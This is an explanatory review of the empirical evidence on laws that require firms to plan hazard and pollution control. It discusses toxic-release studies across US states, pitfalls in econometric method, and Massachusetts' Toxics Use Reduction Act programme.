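# Do laws that require firms to plan improve safety and environmental outcomes? The empirical evidence

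## What a planning mandate is and how it might reduce harm

A planning mandate is a law that requires a firm to analyse the hazards of its operations and write a plan for controlling them, but lets the firm choose the measures. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. Governments have applied it to food, dangerous chemicals, toxic waste, pipelines and offshore drilling, among other things. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, adopted such a rule in 1992 for plants handling highly hazardous chemicals. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture adopted one for meat and poultry processors, who must identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. It is hard to establish whether these laws reduce harm, because they specify neither the equipment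 a firm must install nor the result it must achieve.

### One plant under three kinds of rule

When a factory cleans metal parts in an open tank of toxic solvent, some of the solvent evaporates. Workers breathe in part of the vapour, and the rest drifts over the neighbourhood.

A prescriptive standard specifies the equipment or practice the factory must use, such as a certain type of carbon filter above the tank. An inspector can quickly see whether the filter is there. But the firm has little reason to look for anything better, and the filter may not work well on a tank of unusual design.

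A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit of two tonnes of solvent leaving the site each year. The factory can meet the limit by fitting a filter, covering the tank or switching to a water-based cleaner, whichever costs least, but someone has to measure the vapour that escapes.

Under a planning mandate, a factory that uses solvent has to trace how much it buys and where the solvent goes, list ways of using or losing less, estimate what each would cost, and write down what it intends to do. The law doesn't require it to install a filter or meet an emissions limit. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) defines this type of regulation as one that imposes neither the means nor the end. One hope behind such laws is that the factory will find opportunities for source reduction, which means changing inputs or processes so that less waste arises, whereas a filter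 only catches waste that already exists.

Most industries are subject to a mix of these rules. US pipeline operators face all three kinds, as the National Academies describe in *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018). They must run a low-voltage current through steel pipe to prevent external corrosion, a well-understood problem with a standard solution. They must keep pressure below a maximum set by a formula, but may choose the steel and wall thickness. And they must write their own programme to prevent damage from diggers and ploughs, since that danger depends on who lives and works near the pipe.

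The labels cause some confusion. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from the same study, notes that some professionals also call planning mandates "performance-based", although the mandates don't set a level of performance. Planning mandates are also prescriptive in one sense, because they specify how managers must manage.

### When planning suits the problem

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give the standard account of when a government should require firms to plan. They start from how hard it is for the government to get the information it needs. If it can easily measure the outcome it cares about, or a good proxy, a performance standard is workable. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can work out once which equipment is best and require it everywhere. The theoretical case for planning mandates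 is strongest where the outcome is hard to monitor and firms differ widely, so that the people who run each plant know things about it that an inspector would miss.

Food fits the description fairly well. Inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results come back. Firms also vary widely, even within a narrow trade. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote its fruit juice rule, it observed that no two processors use the same source of materials or the same technique. Chemical accidents also fit, because they are rare and no laboratory test can show whether a facility handles chemicals safely. OSHA's rule also covered more than 25,000 very different facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote.

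Coglianese points out in *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that the conditions that lead regulators to adopt planning mandates also make it hard to ensure that the mandates work. A government that cannot measure the outcome or specify the remedy will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Researchers face the same difficulty, and their best data tend to come from harms that are comparatively easy to count, such as routine toxic releases, where the theoretical case for relying on plans is weaker.

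### How far the duty goes

Some laws require firms only to write a plan. Since 1989, Massachusetts has required large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, but not to carry out the plan. US rules on meat safety and chemical accidents require firms to carry out their plans too. Governments can add an outside check to either kind of law. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, whereas the US FDA looks at such plans during later inspections. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each plan.

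Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative and which the firm learns only by planning. E(M) is the gain it expects beforehand. Without penalties, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. Penalties lower both thresholds. If P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning and P₂ the expected penalty for not carrying out a finished plan, the firm plans when E(M) − C > −P₁ and carries out the plan when M > −P₂.

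In their example, a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves $1 million and a 90% chance of finding nothing worth doing, so the expected saving, E(M), is $100,000. A firm that can do the study for $80,000 will do it without a law. A plan-only law relies on cases where the study costs more than the expected saving, such as $150,000. The firm would not do this study voluntarily, but if the law requires it and the firm finds the saving, it will make the change without further pressure.

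If there is also a 10% chance that the study turns up a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls to minus $100,000. The firm that would have spent $80,000 to study its process now prefers not to study it. A duty to carry out plans can therefore discourage honest analysis, unless the law also requires the analysis and lets the regulator examine it. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is probably one where firms lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act. In that situation a government has to enforce both planning and action, which demands the most of its staff.

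Another reason not to enforce plans, given in Coglianese's essay, is that enforcement would punish firms for setting ambitious goals. That seems right, but an unenforced plan helps only where the measures in it pay for themselves. Outside review also has drawbacks, since advance approval takes up officials' time and a private auditor paid by the firm has some incentive to be lenient.

### The chain from law to less harm

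A planning mandate can fail at any of four steps. The law has to get firms to do an analysis, the analysis has to produce a sound plan, the plan has to change what people do, and the change has to prevent harm.

Firms may skip the analysis or do it poorly. Some lack the staff. When US regulators extended planning duties to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they could not run the required system with a handful of engineers, according to the National Academies. Of 47 US meat and poultry plants whose plans officials examined in depth in 2000–01, 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis, even though government inspectors were permanently on site. A mandate also changes nothing at firms that already did this work, even if they comply fully.

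A firm can analyze its hazards competently and still write a poor plan. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors would not find themselves, particularly if the remedy is expensive. The main reason to ask firms to plan is that insiders can spot hazards that outsiders cannot, but these hazards are also the easiest to leave out of the plan.

Firms can also engage in paper compliance, which means having the required document without doing what it describes. Inspectors may not catch it. In about half of the FDA's early visits to fish processors, the production line inspectors had come to check was not running, so they could only read the records.

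Even when firms change their practices, the changes may not reduce harm. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) cites research on British sites that had adopted environmental management systems, which are formal internal routines for setting goals, training staff and auditing progress. Those sites kept better records and trained more workers than similar sites, but had no fewer accidents. Similarly, in offshore oil, measures that prevent falls and other everyday injuries may do little to prevent explosions.

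A planning mandate's average effect shrinks because some firms fall short at each step between the legal requirement and a reduction in harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of firms analyse their hazards seriously, 70% of those write a plan that addresses the main one, 60% of those carry it out, and the measure then cuts harm at those firms by 30%. Harm across the industry falls by about 10% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3). A modest average effect can therefore include large gains at some firms, and researchers cannot tell from a finding of no effect alone which step failed.

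### Have firms already found the savings?

Whether plan-only laws can reduce harm depends on an old dispute in economics about whether firms overlook ways to save money. One side argues that if using less solvent saved money, profit-seeking factories would already be doing it.

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, answered that firms do miss profitable savings, because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. Their evidence included Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised firms on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades that firms reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before joining. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such cases are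 special and that the savings are tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. According to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the offsetting savings were less than $2 billion.

Those totals count against the idea that regulation in general pays for itself. They are weaker evidence against planning mandates, because the case for those mandates requires only that some firms have missed some savings. Coglianese and Lazer take a middle position, arguing that a firm may rationally decline to look for savings that exist because searching costs money. But they add that if the search costs more than it saves, the firm is still worse off, whatever the public gains.

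More recent evidence from energy use suggests that firms do miss profitable savings, and that lack of knowledge is only part of the reason. Litjens and Thewissen, in *Direct Regulation and the Private Energy-Efficiency Gap*, studied 10,805 Dutch firms that were legally required to carry out every energy-saving measure with a payback of five years or less. The firms carried out about 70% of the measures that applied to them, and classed only 1.5% as uneconomic. The regulator drew up the list, so some of the neglected measures may have been less profitable than they looked. Still, firms with ready cash did more, and firms of every kind favoured changes in behaviour over purchases of equipment, which suggests that money is also an obstacle, and a plan can identify savings but not fund them.

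The closest to a clean test of compulsory study comes from New York City, which requires owners of large buildings to commission energy audits and randomly assigns the year in which they must comply. Kontokosta, Spiegel-Feld and Papadopoulos (2020), in *The impact of mandatory energy audits on building energy use*, followed about 4,000 buildings and found that energy use fell by roughly 2.5% in apartment blocks and 4.9% in offices. The same law requires owners to tune up existing equipment, so the audits may not account for the whole reduction. This evidence suggests that compulsory study uncovers some savings, but modest ones. If a plan-only law works mainly by uncovering low-cost savings, its effect should fade once firms have used them up.

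### Separating the law's effect from everything else

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same firms without the law. Suppose a state's plants released 1,000 tonnes of solvent in the year before a planning law and 700 tonnes five years later. If cheaper cleaners would have brought the figure down to 800 anyway, the law accounts for only 100 tonnes of the 300-tonne reduction. Researchers can't observe the 800, so they have to estimate it, which they can rarely do from a single case. Coglianese and Nash cite Louisiana Pacific, a wood-products company that adopted an environmental management system after the EPA sued it over air pollution. Waste fell at one of its plants, but the lawsuit might explain both the system and the improvement.

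Difference-in-differences uses similar firms that the law does not cover to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose releases fell by 30% in the regulated state and by 20%, from 500 tonnes to 400, in a neighbouring state without the law over the same years. The estimated effect of the law is then a reduction of 10 percentage points. The method assumes that without the law, releases would have changed by the same percentage in both states.

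Selection bias arises when the places or firms under a rule already differed from the others before the rule applied. Suppose careful firms average two accidents a year, careless firms average six, and only the careful ones write plans. Firms with plans will then average four fewer accidents a year than firms without, even if the plans do nothing.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad year to be followed by a more ordinary one. A shipyard that averages four accidents a year will occasionally have nine. If the regulator demands a plan after that year, the next year's count will probably be closer to four whatever the plan contains, and anyone who simply compares the two years will attribute the drop of about five accidents to the plan.

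Much of the research on pollution uses the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public US register to which larger plants report how much of each listed chemical they release in a year. Congress created it in 1986, and by 1995 it covered more than 20,000 manufacturing plants and some 320 chemicals, according to Porter and van der Linde. The plants supply the figures themselves, and the figures measure quantities released, not people's exposure or illness. Publishing the figures may also have reduced releases. Coglianese and Nash recount that some managers were shocked to find their companies near the top of the list of polluters and began setting targets. Since that pressure applied in every state, researchers can learn little about one state's planning law from a fall in its TRI figures unless they compare it with the figures in other states.

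### What each kind of evidence can show

The research on planning mandates is of several kinds, and they do not all answer the same question.

- Comparisons of regulated and unregulated states or firms over time can put a number on a law's average effect. They are only as good as the comparison group.
- A programme's own records show in detail what firms used, planned and changed. Without outside firms to compare, they cannot show how much of the change was due to the law.
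- Accident counts before and after a rule are often all there is when the rule covers nearly a whole industry. Other changes in the same years are then hard to rule out.
- Counts by location or cause do better where a rule covers only some sites or some types of failure, because the remainder can serve as a comparison.
- Laboratory samples of food measure contamination directly. Illness figures are closer to the harm that matters, but many things besides factory plans affect them.
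- Randomised experiments deal with selection best, though they are more likely to test one component, such as an audit, than a whole law.
- Fieldwork, surveys and accident investigations can show which link in the chain broke and why. They are poor guides to how often it breaks, and investigators mostly visit the places where something went wrong.

All of these methods work less well for rare disasters. The National Academies report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes the effectiveness of rules against such disasters as inherently difficult to assess. With so few events to count, a study has little statistical power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a real effect.

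## Comparing states: toxic releases under pollution prevention planning laws

Routine toxic releases are far easier to study than rare disasters because thousands of US plants have reported theirs every year since the late 1980s. Only 14 states required plants to write pollution prevention plans during the 1990s, so researchers can also make a difference-in-differences comparison between those states and the rest.

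Minnesota's law, for example, requires each plan to identify specific steps that are technically and economically practicable over at least the next three years (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2014). The plant must keep the plan on site and update it every two years.

The main studies disagree about what planning laws achieved. Bennear found that plants under these laws cut their releases by about 30% more than other plants. Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, found that planning duties led large firms' plants to adopt more prevention practices without meaningfully reducing pollution. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a fall of 11% to 15%, but they studied state programmes of advice, grants, fees and penalties, so their estimate does not isolate the effect of a duty to plan.

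### Fourteen states against the rest

Bennear used the TRI to follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in the 14 states with changes elsewhere. Stavins and Miller write in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the research project for the EPA that produced her paper, that plants under the laws reduced their releases by 30% more than plants outside them. The comparison group matters because reported releases had fallen by more than 45% nationally since the TRI began.

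The standard regression for a comparison of this kind is

ln(Rᵢₛₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + δLₛₜ + βXᵢₛₜ + εᵢₛₜ

R is the amount that plant i in state s releases in year t. αᵢ accounts for everything about a plant that stays the same, such as its location, and γₜ accounts for whatever affects releases at all plants in a given year, such as a recession. L equals 1 if the state has a planning law in that year and 0 if it doesn't. X stands for other measured influences and ε for unmeasured ones. The number of interest is δ, and because the equation uses the logarithm of releases, a 30% reduction corresponds to a δ of about −0.36 (e^−0.36 is roughly 0.70).

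The reliability of the estimate depends partly on the choice of comparison plants. According to an earlier progress report by Stavins and Miller, the team took its list of state programmes from the National Pollution Prevention Roundtable, then checked it against state websites and by telephoning programme directors. In case greener states both pass planning laws and pollute less, the team collected the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress. It also gathered census data and information on which federal air toxics rules applied.

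Bennear looked at three outcomes: the pounds of toxic chemicals a plant released, whether it engaged in source reduction, and how many chemicals it reported. She highlights improvements in the first two. The number of chemicals is mainly a check, because a plant that drops below the reporting threshold for a chemical no longer appears in the register for it and so appears to have cut those releases to zero.

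Some of the difference between states in source reduction may reflect what plants recorded rather than what they did. Plants describe their own prevention work in their TRI reports, and a plant that has just written a plan already has a list of that work. The fall in pounds released is harder to explain this way, although plants estimate those figures themselves too.

It is also unclear which part of the laws caused the improvement Bennear found. The 14 states required plants to file public progress reports as well as to plan, and four states required annual public disclosure of the toxic chemicals that plants used. Stavins and Miller argue that annual progress reports make it easier to compare plants within an industry, which in theory can produce this kind of improvement. The 30% estimate therefore reflects the combined effect of planning and public disclosure, and a law that lets firms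 keep their plans and progress private might have a smaller effect.

Thirty percent is large compared with the energy savings of 2.5% to 4.9% that followed New York's compulsory building audits. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a plant can sometimes stop using a solvent, while a building always needs some energy. Still, a gap that large is a reason to examine carefully what else might have differed between the states.

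Secondary accounts usually add that the effect lasted about six years. The National Academies cite Bennear's paper, among others, for the more general point that the effect of planning duties may be hard to sustain, because some firms come to treat planning as a paperwork exercise once they have dealt with the easier problems.

A fading effect could mean two different things. Suppose plants in a planning state cut releases from 1,000 tonnes to 700 within three years and stay there, while plants elsewhere take nine years to reach 700. The gap between the states closes, and a regression would show the effect disappearing, but the law would have brought the reduction forward by six years and people near the plants would have been exposed to less in the meantime. If instead releases in the planning state rose back towards the level elsewhere, the law would have reduced them only temporarily,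 while firms were paying attention to them. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at how releases changed over time in both groups of states, not just at the gap between them.

### Why large firms' plants look different

Ramirez Harrington examined plants owned by firms in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, from 1991 to 2001. She distinguished between state legislation on toxic waste, reporting requirements, mandatory planning and numerical goals for reducing pollution. Plants in states with mandatory planning adopted more prevention practices, even where the state did not emphasise toxic waste. The effect was greater at plants that already had experience with prevention. Yet she concluded that neither planning nor reporting requirements were meaningfully reducing pollution.

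This result and Bennear's can both be right if other provisions in the states' packages of duties, or other policies in the same states, accounted for much of the 30% reduction. Bennear compared states that had such a package with states that did not, and Ramirez Harrington also found that toxic waste legislation as a whole reduced releases. The planning requirement itself would then have had less effect than the 30% figure suggests.

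The difference in firms probably matters as well. A company in the S&P 500 probably had environmental staff and some kind of plan before any state required one. Bennear's 31,000 plants must include many small and medium-sized businesses that had neither. Planning laws may therefore help the plants that had previously paid the least attention to their pollution, although the finding that experienced plants responded more strongly to mandatory planning doesn't fit this explanation well.

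The two studies' results may also differ because of the type of regression used. Ramirez Harrington used dynamic panel models, which typically allow this year's releases to depend on last year's. Suppose 80% of any change in a plant's log releases carries over to the next year, and a law's immediate effect is −0.06. The eventual effect is −0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or −0.30, a reduction of about 26%. A small immediate coefficient can therefore be compatible with a substantial reduction later, and comparing the two studies' coefficients without this conversion may exaggerate their disagreement.

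We can't tell how much each of these differences contributes. Running both models on both sets of plants would settle this. Until someone does that, the 30% figure seems to reflect the effect of whole laws on a broad mix of manufacturers, and seems a poor guide to what a planning duty alone would do at large, well-staffed companies.

*Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a later review by Bennear and Coglianese, describes the gains from flexible regulation as "marginal and at times only potential". That category includes emissions trading and voluntary programmes as well as planning laws.

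### From prevention projects to smaller releases

Ramirez Harrington's result indicates that plants acted in response to the planning requirement, but their actions seem not to have reduced pollution much. It is therefore worth testing, separately from the laws, whether prevention projects reduce releases at all.

Ranson and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of pollution prevention*, used TRI data from 1991 to 2012 to test the effect of individual source reduction projects. When a plant carried out a project aimed at one chemical, they compared the change in its releases of that chemical with the change in its releases of other chemicals, and with the change in releases of the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The first comparison accounts for a fall in production, which would reduce all of the plant's releases, and the second accounts for a new process that makes the chemical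 obsolete throughout the industry.

Both comparisons can be misleading when a plant substitutes one chemical for another. If a plant replaces half of solvent A with solvent B, releases of A might fall from 100 tonnes to 50 while releases of B rise from 100 to 150. Comparing A with B would make the project appear to have cut A by 100 percentage points, although total releases have not changed. Comparing the plant with other plants avoids that exaggeration but still leaves out the extra 50 tonnes of B. The timing of projects is another problem, because managers may launch one when they were going to replace the equipment anyway.

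Waste can also move between destinations. A plant that sends solvent to an incinerator instead of letting it evaporate reports a smaller release but generates just as much waste. Lee and Bi (2019), in *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution*, examined this with TRI data from 1991 to 2011, using the ratio of water releases to air releases and the ratios of treatment and recycling to total releases. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes and treats 200, a treatment-to-release ratio of 2. If it halves its waste at source, it might release 50 tonnes and treat 100, leaving the ratio at 2. If it instead moves 50 tonnes from the air to the incinerator, it releases 50 and treats 250, and the ratio rises to 5. Releases fall by half in both cases, so release totals alone cannot show whether the plant reduced its waste or moved it.

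These studies cover projects that plants chose to carry out, and firms presumably choose the promising ones first. Projects that a manager lists to satisfy a planning law may be less effective, so even strong evidence that the average project works would not show whether these additional projects work as well.

### Advice, fees and fines

Bui and Kapon followed 6,486 plants that reported to the TRI every year from 1988 to 2003. They identified six types of state programme: technical assistance such as hotlines and site visits, educational seminars, grants, awards, filing fees for TRI reports, and penalties for failing to report. None of the six is a requirement to write a plan. Nearly all states had at least one of these programmes, which Bui and Kapon call voluntary because none requires a plant to pollute less.

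Their regression resembles the one above, with extra terms for federal grants and for the spread of ideas between states. They put the average effect of a state programme at an 11% to 15% fall in releases. Converting their coefficients exactly gives a fall of about 10% for all TRI chemicals and 16% for chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act does not cover. The margin of error for the 10% figure is roughly 3% to 17%. For every $100,000 in federal matching funds a state received, releases at the average plant there fell by a further 1% to 1.5% the following year.

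Technical assistance was the programme most clearly associated with lower releases of chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act, a reduction of about 20%. For all chemicals together, filing fees were associated with a rise of about 22% in reported releases, and penalties for not reporting were associated with a fall of about 23%. A filing fee is unlikely to make a factory pollute more. Bui and Kapon suggest that fees give officials another opportunity to scrutinise the reports, in which case the rise would reflect fuller reporting. Every study that uses the TRI could have a similar problem, because a planning law that makes plants measure their waste more carefully could raise reported releases while actual releases fall.

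Eleven states in the sample set numerical goals for reducing toxic releases or hazardous waste, with no penalty for missing them. After adoption, total releases in those states were about 17% higher than the model predicts, and they were higher still after the target date. The increase disappears when Bui and Kapon leave out chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act, and they think it may reflect overlapping rules and the small number of states. Ramirez Harrington found that numerical goals reduced pollution only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement action. Neither study offers much evidence that numerical goals work without enforcement.

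Perhaps the most useful finding for judging planning laws is that one state's programmes can reduce releases in other states. For each plant, Bui and Kapon measured the share of its industry in other states that had access to technical assistance or seminars. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the plant's own releases fell by about 10%, even though its own state had done nothing new. Programmes in neighbouring states mattered much less than programmes that reached the same industry. Engineers presumably learn from trade contacts, suppliers and sister plants.

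If planning laws spread ideas in the same way, a comparison of states will understate their effect. Suppose a law cuts releases by 15% in its own state and, through shared know-how, by 5% at similar plants elsewhere. The comparison will show a difference of only about 10 percentage points. But the spillover estimate may also reflect some of the many other changes in manufacturing during the few years around 1990 when the share of an industry with access to these programmes rose.

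### Which states adopted, and why

States do not adopt planning laws at random. A state with an active environmental movement may pass a planning law, inspect its factories more often and attract cleaner firms at about the same time, so its plants might have improved faster even without the law.

In Bui and Kapon's data, average releases per plant in states that adopted a programme before 1990 were 78% of those in states that adopted one after 1990, and the mix of industries also differed. The plant term αᵢ removes differences that are constant over time, but differences in trend could still bias the estimate.

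The study gives three reasons to think that adoption was not a response to trends in releases. First, usable TRI figures did not become public until October 1990, by which time 27 states had already adopted a programme, so legislators there could not have been reacting to the figures. Second, the study ran a statistical test that used each state's debt relative to its revenue as a source of variation in adoption unrelated to pollution, and found no sign of such a response. Third, it repeated the analysis as if each state had adopted its programme one to four years earlier than it did. If releases had already been falling faster in adopting states, this should have produced an apparent effect, but it did not.

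These checks are helpful but not conclusive. Legislators did not need the TRI to know that voters were worried about a local factory. A state's debt may be related to its economy, and so to how much its factories produce. Bui and Kapon acknowledge that the test using false dates is less clean than they would like, because the TRI data start in 1988 and 61% of their plants were in states that had adopted by 1989. Most plants therefore have hardly any earlier years to check for a different trend.

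Research on the planning laws themselves has the same shortage of data from before the laws passed. A state that passed its law in 1990 or 1991 has at most three years of usable TRI data beforehand. There is even less data on source reduction, which Congress added to the TRI only with the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. The 31,000 plants are also not independent tests, because all the plants in a state come under the law together. Bennear's evidence therefore rests on 14 decisions by legislatures, and an unrelated change in a few large states could shift the result.

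The voluntary 33/50 programme illustrates how easily a national trend can be mistaken for a programme's success. The EPA invited over 5,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 priority chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies met the final target a year early, but researchers have disagreed about whether participation made any difference. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) raise the possibility that voluntary programmes of this sort are merely credited with reductions that were already under way.

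### Overlap with the Clean Air Act

Federal law was changing during the same period. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to set technology-based standards, which are prescriptive or close to it, for major sources of toxic air pollution. These standards applied nationwide, but their effects varied by industry. *Retrospective analyses are hard* reports that petroleum refineries, pharmaceutical plants and wood furniture makers achieved little or no additional reduction in response, unlike some other industries. If the industries that did respond were concentrated in states with planning laws, a simple comparison of states would attribute to those laws reductions that the federal standards caused.

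Bennear controlled for federal air toxics rules. Bui and Kapon also repeated their analysis without any chemical regulated under the Clean Air Act, which removed about half of all releases by weight. They found that the TRI's labels for these chemicals were unreliable. The Act covers all 17 of the 33/50 chemicals, but only two were labeled that way in the TRI. Earlier researchers who relied on the labels may therefore have failed to separate the two sets of rules.

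When Bui and Kapon excluded these chemicals, the estimated effect of state programmes grew from about 10% to 16%. The Clean Air Act is therefore unlikely to explain their result. This is weaker evidence that the Act doesn't explain Bennear's result, because the programmes differ.

### Pounds, plants and harm

Bennear's study and Bui and Kapon's study both measure releases by weight, so a pound of a highly toxic metal counts the same as a pound of a mild solvent. If a plant that releases 1,000 pounds of one chemical switches to releasing 600 pounds of another that is five times as toxic, its releases fall by 40% but its toxicity-weighted total triples. Measuring by weight could also understate the benefits of planning, if plants cut their most dangerous chemicals first. Stavins and Miller's team considered using an EPA model that converts releases into estimates of risk, but Bennear's paper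 uses pounds as its outcome.

Exposure also depends on where the waste is released. Air accounted for 60% of releases in Bui and Kapon's sample, and land and underground disposal for 39%. Moving waste from a chimney near houses to a sealed underground well may reduce exposure considerably without changing total releases.

A percentage cut at the typical plant also does not translate directly into an equal cut in a state's total releases, because a regression on the logarithm of releases gives a 30% cut at a small plant the same weight as a 30% cut at a huge one. Suppose 99 plants each release 1,000 pounds and one releases a million. If the small plants all cut their releases by 30% and the large one does nothing, the average cut per plant is almost 30%, but total releases fall by less than 3%. Releases in the TRI are very uneven. The average in Bui and Kapon's sample was about 197,000 pounds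 a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 million.

A sample of only surviving plants can also miss the effects that regulation has through plant closures. Bui and Kapon's sample leaves out every plant that opened, closed or dropped out of the register between 1988 and 2003, which removes about two-thirds of the available observations. In a companion study of chlorine manufacturing, Stavins and Miller report that environmental regulation spread cleaner technology mainly by hastening the closure of older plants, and did little to make existing plants convert.

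### States that adopt at different dates

Since the late 2010s, econometricians have come to distrust the standard regression when places adopt a policy at different dates and the policy's effect changes over time. They distrust it because it sometimes uses places that already have the policy as the comparison group for places just adopting it.

To see what can go wrong, suppose two states would each release 100 tonnes a year without a planning law. The law cuts a state's releases by 10 tonnes in its first year and by 30 in its second, because firms take time to carry out their plans. State A adopts the law in year 2 and State B in year 3.

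| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, releases fall by 10 tonnes in A and do not change in B, which correctly suggests a reduction of 10. Between years 2 and 3, B adopts the law and its releases fall by 10, but A's fall by 20 because its law is still taking effect. Since A's legal status did not change that year, the regression uses A as the benchmark, and B's new law appears to have raised releases by 10 tonnes. The regression weights the two comparisons equally here, so its estimated effect is zero, although the law reduced releases in both states in every year it was in force.

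If the law's effect fades, the regression overestimates it instead. Suppose the law cuts releases by 30 tonnes in its first year but only 10 in its second. A's releases go from 100 to 70 and then up to 90, while B's stay at 100 and then drop to 70. The regression estimates a reduction of 40 tonnes, more than the law achieved in either state in any year. The true average is about 23. This is the more worrying case for planning laws, given the suspicion that their effects wear off.

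The severity of this problem depends largely on how many places never adopt. Bennear's study is fairly well protected because most states did not pass a planning law and so provide a steady benchmark. However, Bui and Kapon report that 48 states had some sort of pollution prevention programme by May 1991, including most of her benchmark states. Her estimate is therefore better understood as the effect of adding planning and public progress reports when most states already offered advice or grants, or charged fees.

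Bui and Kapon's own estimate is much more vulnerable. About 83% of their plants were in states that had adopted a programme by the end of 1990, and after 1992 only Nebraska had still to adopt one. For most of the period, the only available comparisons were therefore between plants that already had a programme. Only 8% of their observations come from before adoption. For states that adopted before 1990, where they find the largest effect, the only data from before adoption are for 1988, from 1,692 plants. The estimate for states that adopted after 1990 is too imprecise to rule out anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 28%.

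The remedy is to compare each adopting state only with states that have not yet adopted a law, and to estimate the effect separately for each year before and after adoption. The TRI has the release data needed to do this for Bennear's 14 states. This would show whether releases were already diverging before the laws, as far as the few early years of data allow. It would also show whether the 30% difference faded because plants in the planning states increased their releases again or because plants elsewhere reduced theirs.

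## Massachusetts since 1989: what one programme's own records show

The comparisons between states use figures for what leaves a factory. Massachusetts also requires plants to report how much of each listed chemical they use and how much becomes waste before treatment, so its records can show whether plants reduced waste at source or only captured more of it. These figures, which the state has collected since 1990 under its Toxics Use Reduction Act, show large falls. It is harder to tell how much of the fall the planning duty caused, because the law applies to every large user in the covered industries, leaving no similar plants for comparison.

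### What the Act requires

Massachusetts legislators passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act unanimously in 1989, with the backing of both the state's main employers' association and a public-interest campaign group, according to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*. The act applies to facilities in manufacturing and some other industries that have at least ten full-time employees and use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. It covered 425 facilities in 2024, down from a peak of 728 in the early 1990s, according to the state Department of Environmental Protection's latest annual report, *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026).

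Each year a facility reports how much of each chemical it used, shipped in products, generated as by-product, released on site, and sent elsewhere for treatment, recycling or disposal. By-product means all the chemical that ends up as waste, counted before treatment, so a plant can't lower its by-product figure by sending solvent to an incinerator.

Facilities also pay an annual fee that depends on how many listed chemicals they use and how many people they employ. The fees fund two support bodies as well as the department's work on the programme. The Office of Technical Assistance gives companies free, confidential advice. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, runs training, supports research and tests safer cleaning products.

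Every two years the facility must write or update a plan, following the statutory procedure in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11*. Six months before the deadline, the company tells all its employees which chemicals the plan will cover and asks for suggestions. For each production unit, it analyses current and projected chemical use and evaluates technologies, procedures and training that might reduce it. It then lists the measures it intends to adopt, with a schedule and the expected costs and savings of each. A state-certified planner, who may be an employee or a consultant, must approve the plan.

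Each company keeps its plan at the plant and sends the state a summary. The state audits several plans a year. MassDEP can penalise a company that fails to report, plan or pay, but the company does not have to carry out the measures it lists. The first plans were due in July 1994, several years after reporting began, and this gap helps in judging what the plans did.

### The 2006 amendments

By 2006 a facility that had been in the programme from the start was on its seventh round of planning. Amendments that year let a facility that had completed one plan and two updates plan to save other resources, such as energy or water, or run an environmental management system. A facility that chooses the resource plan must plan for toxic chemicals again in the next round.

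The amendments also let the state designate "higher hazard substances", which lowers the reporting threshold from the usual 10,000 or 25,000 pounds a year to 1,000 and so brings in smaller users. When the state designated trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent, in 2008, the number of plants reporting it rose from 9 to 27. Reported use fell by 55% over the next eight years, and by 2024 only six plants still reported it. Reported use of hydrogen fluoride, designated in 2016, fell by only 16% in the first eight years. The legal duties were the same for both substances, but a duty to look for alternatives achieves little where there are no good ones, and part of the contrast is probably because companies that clean metal could switch to water-based systems or sealed degreasing machines.

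### The official results

The Act set a statewide goal of halving toxic by-product between 1987 and 1997. In early reports, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts said that by-product fell 41% from 1990 to 1997, after adjusting for changes in production. By 1998 it reported falls of 48% in by-product and 33% in use since 1990. MassDEP considers the goal met within the programme's first decade, but reporting under the Act began in 1990, so those reports do not measure the change from 1987 to 1990.

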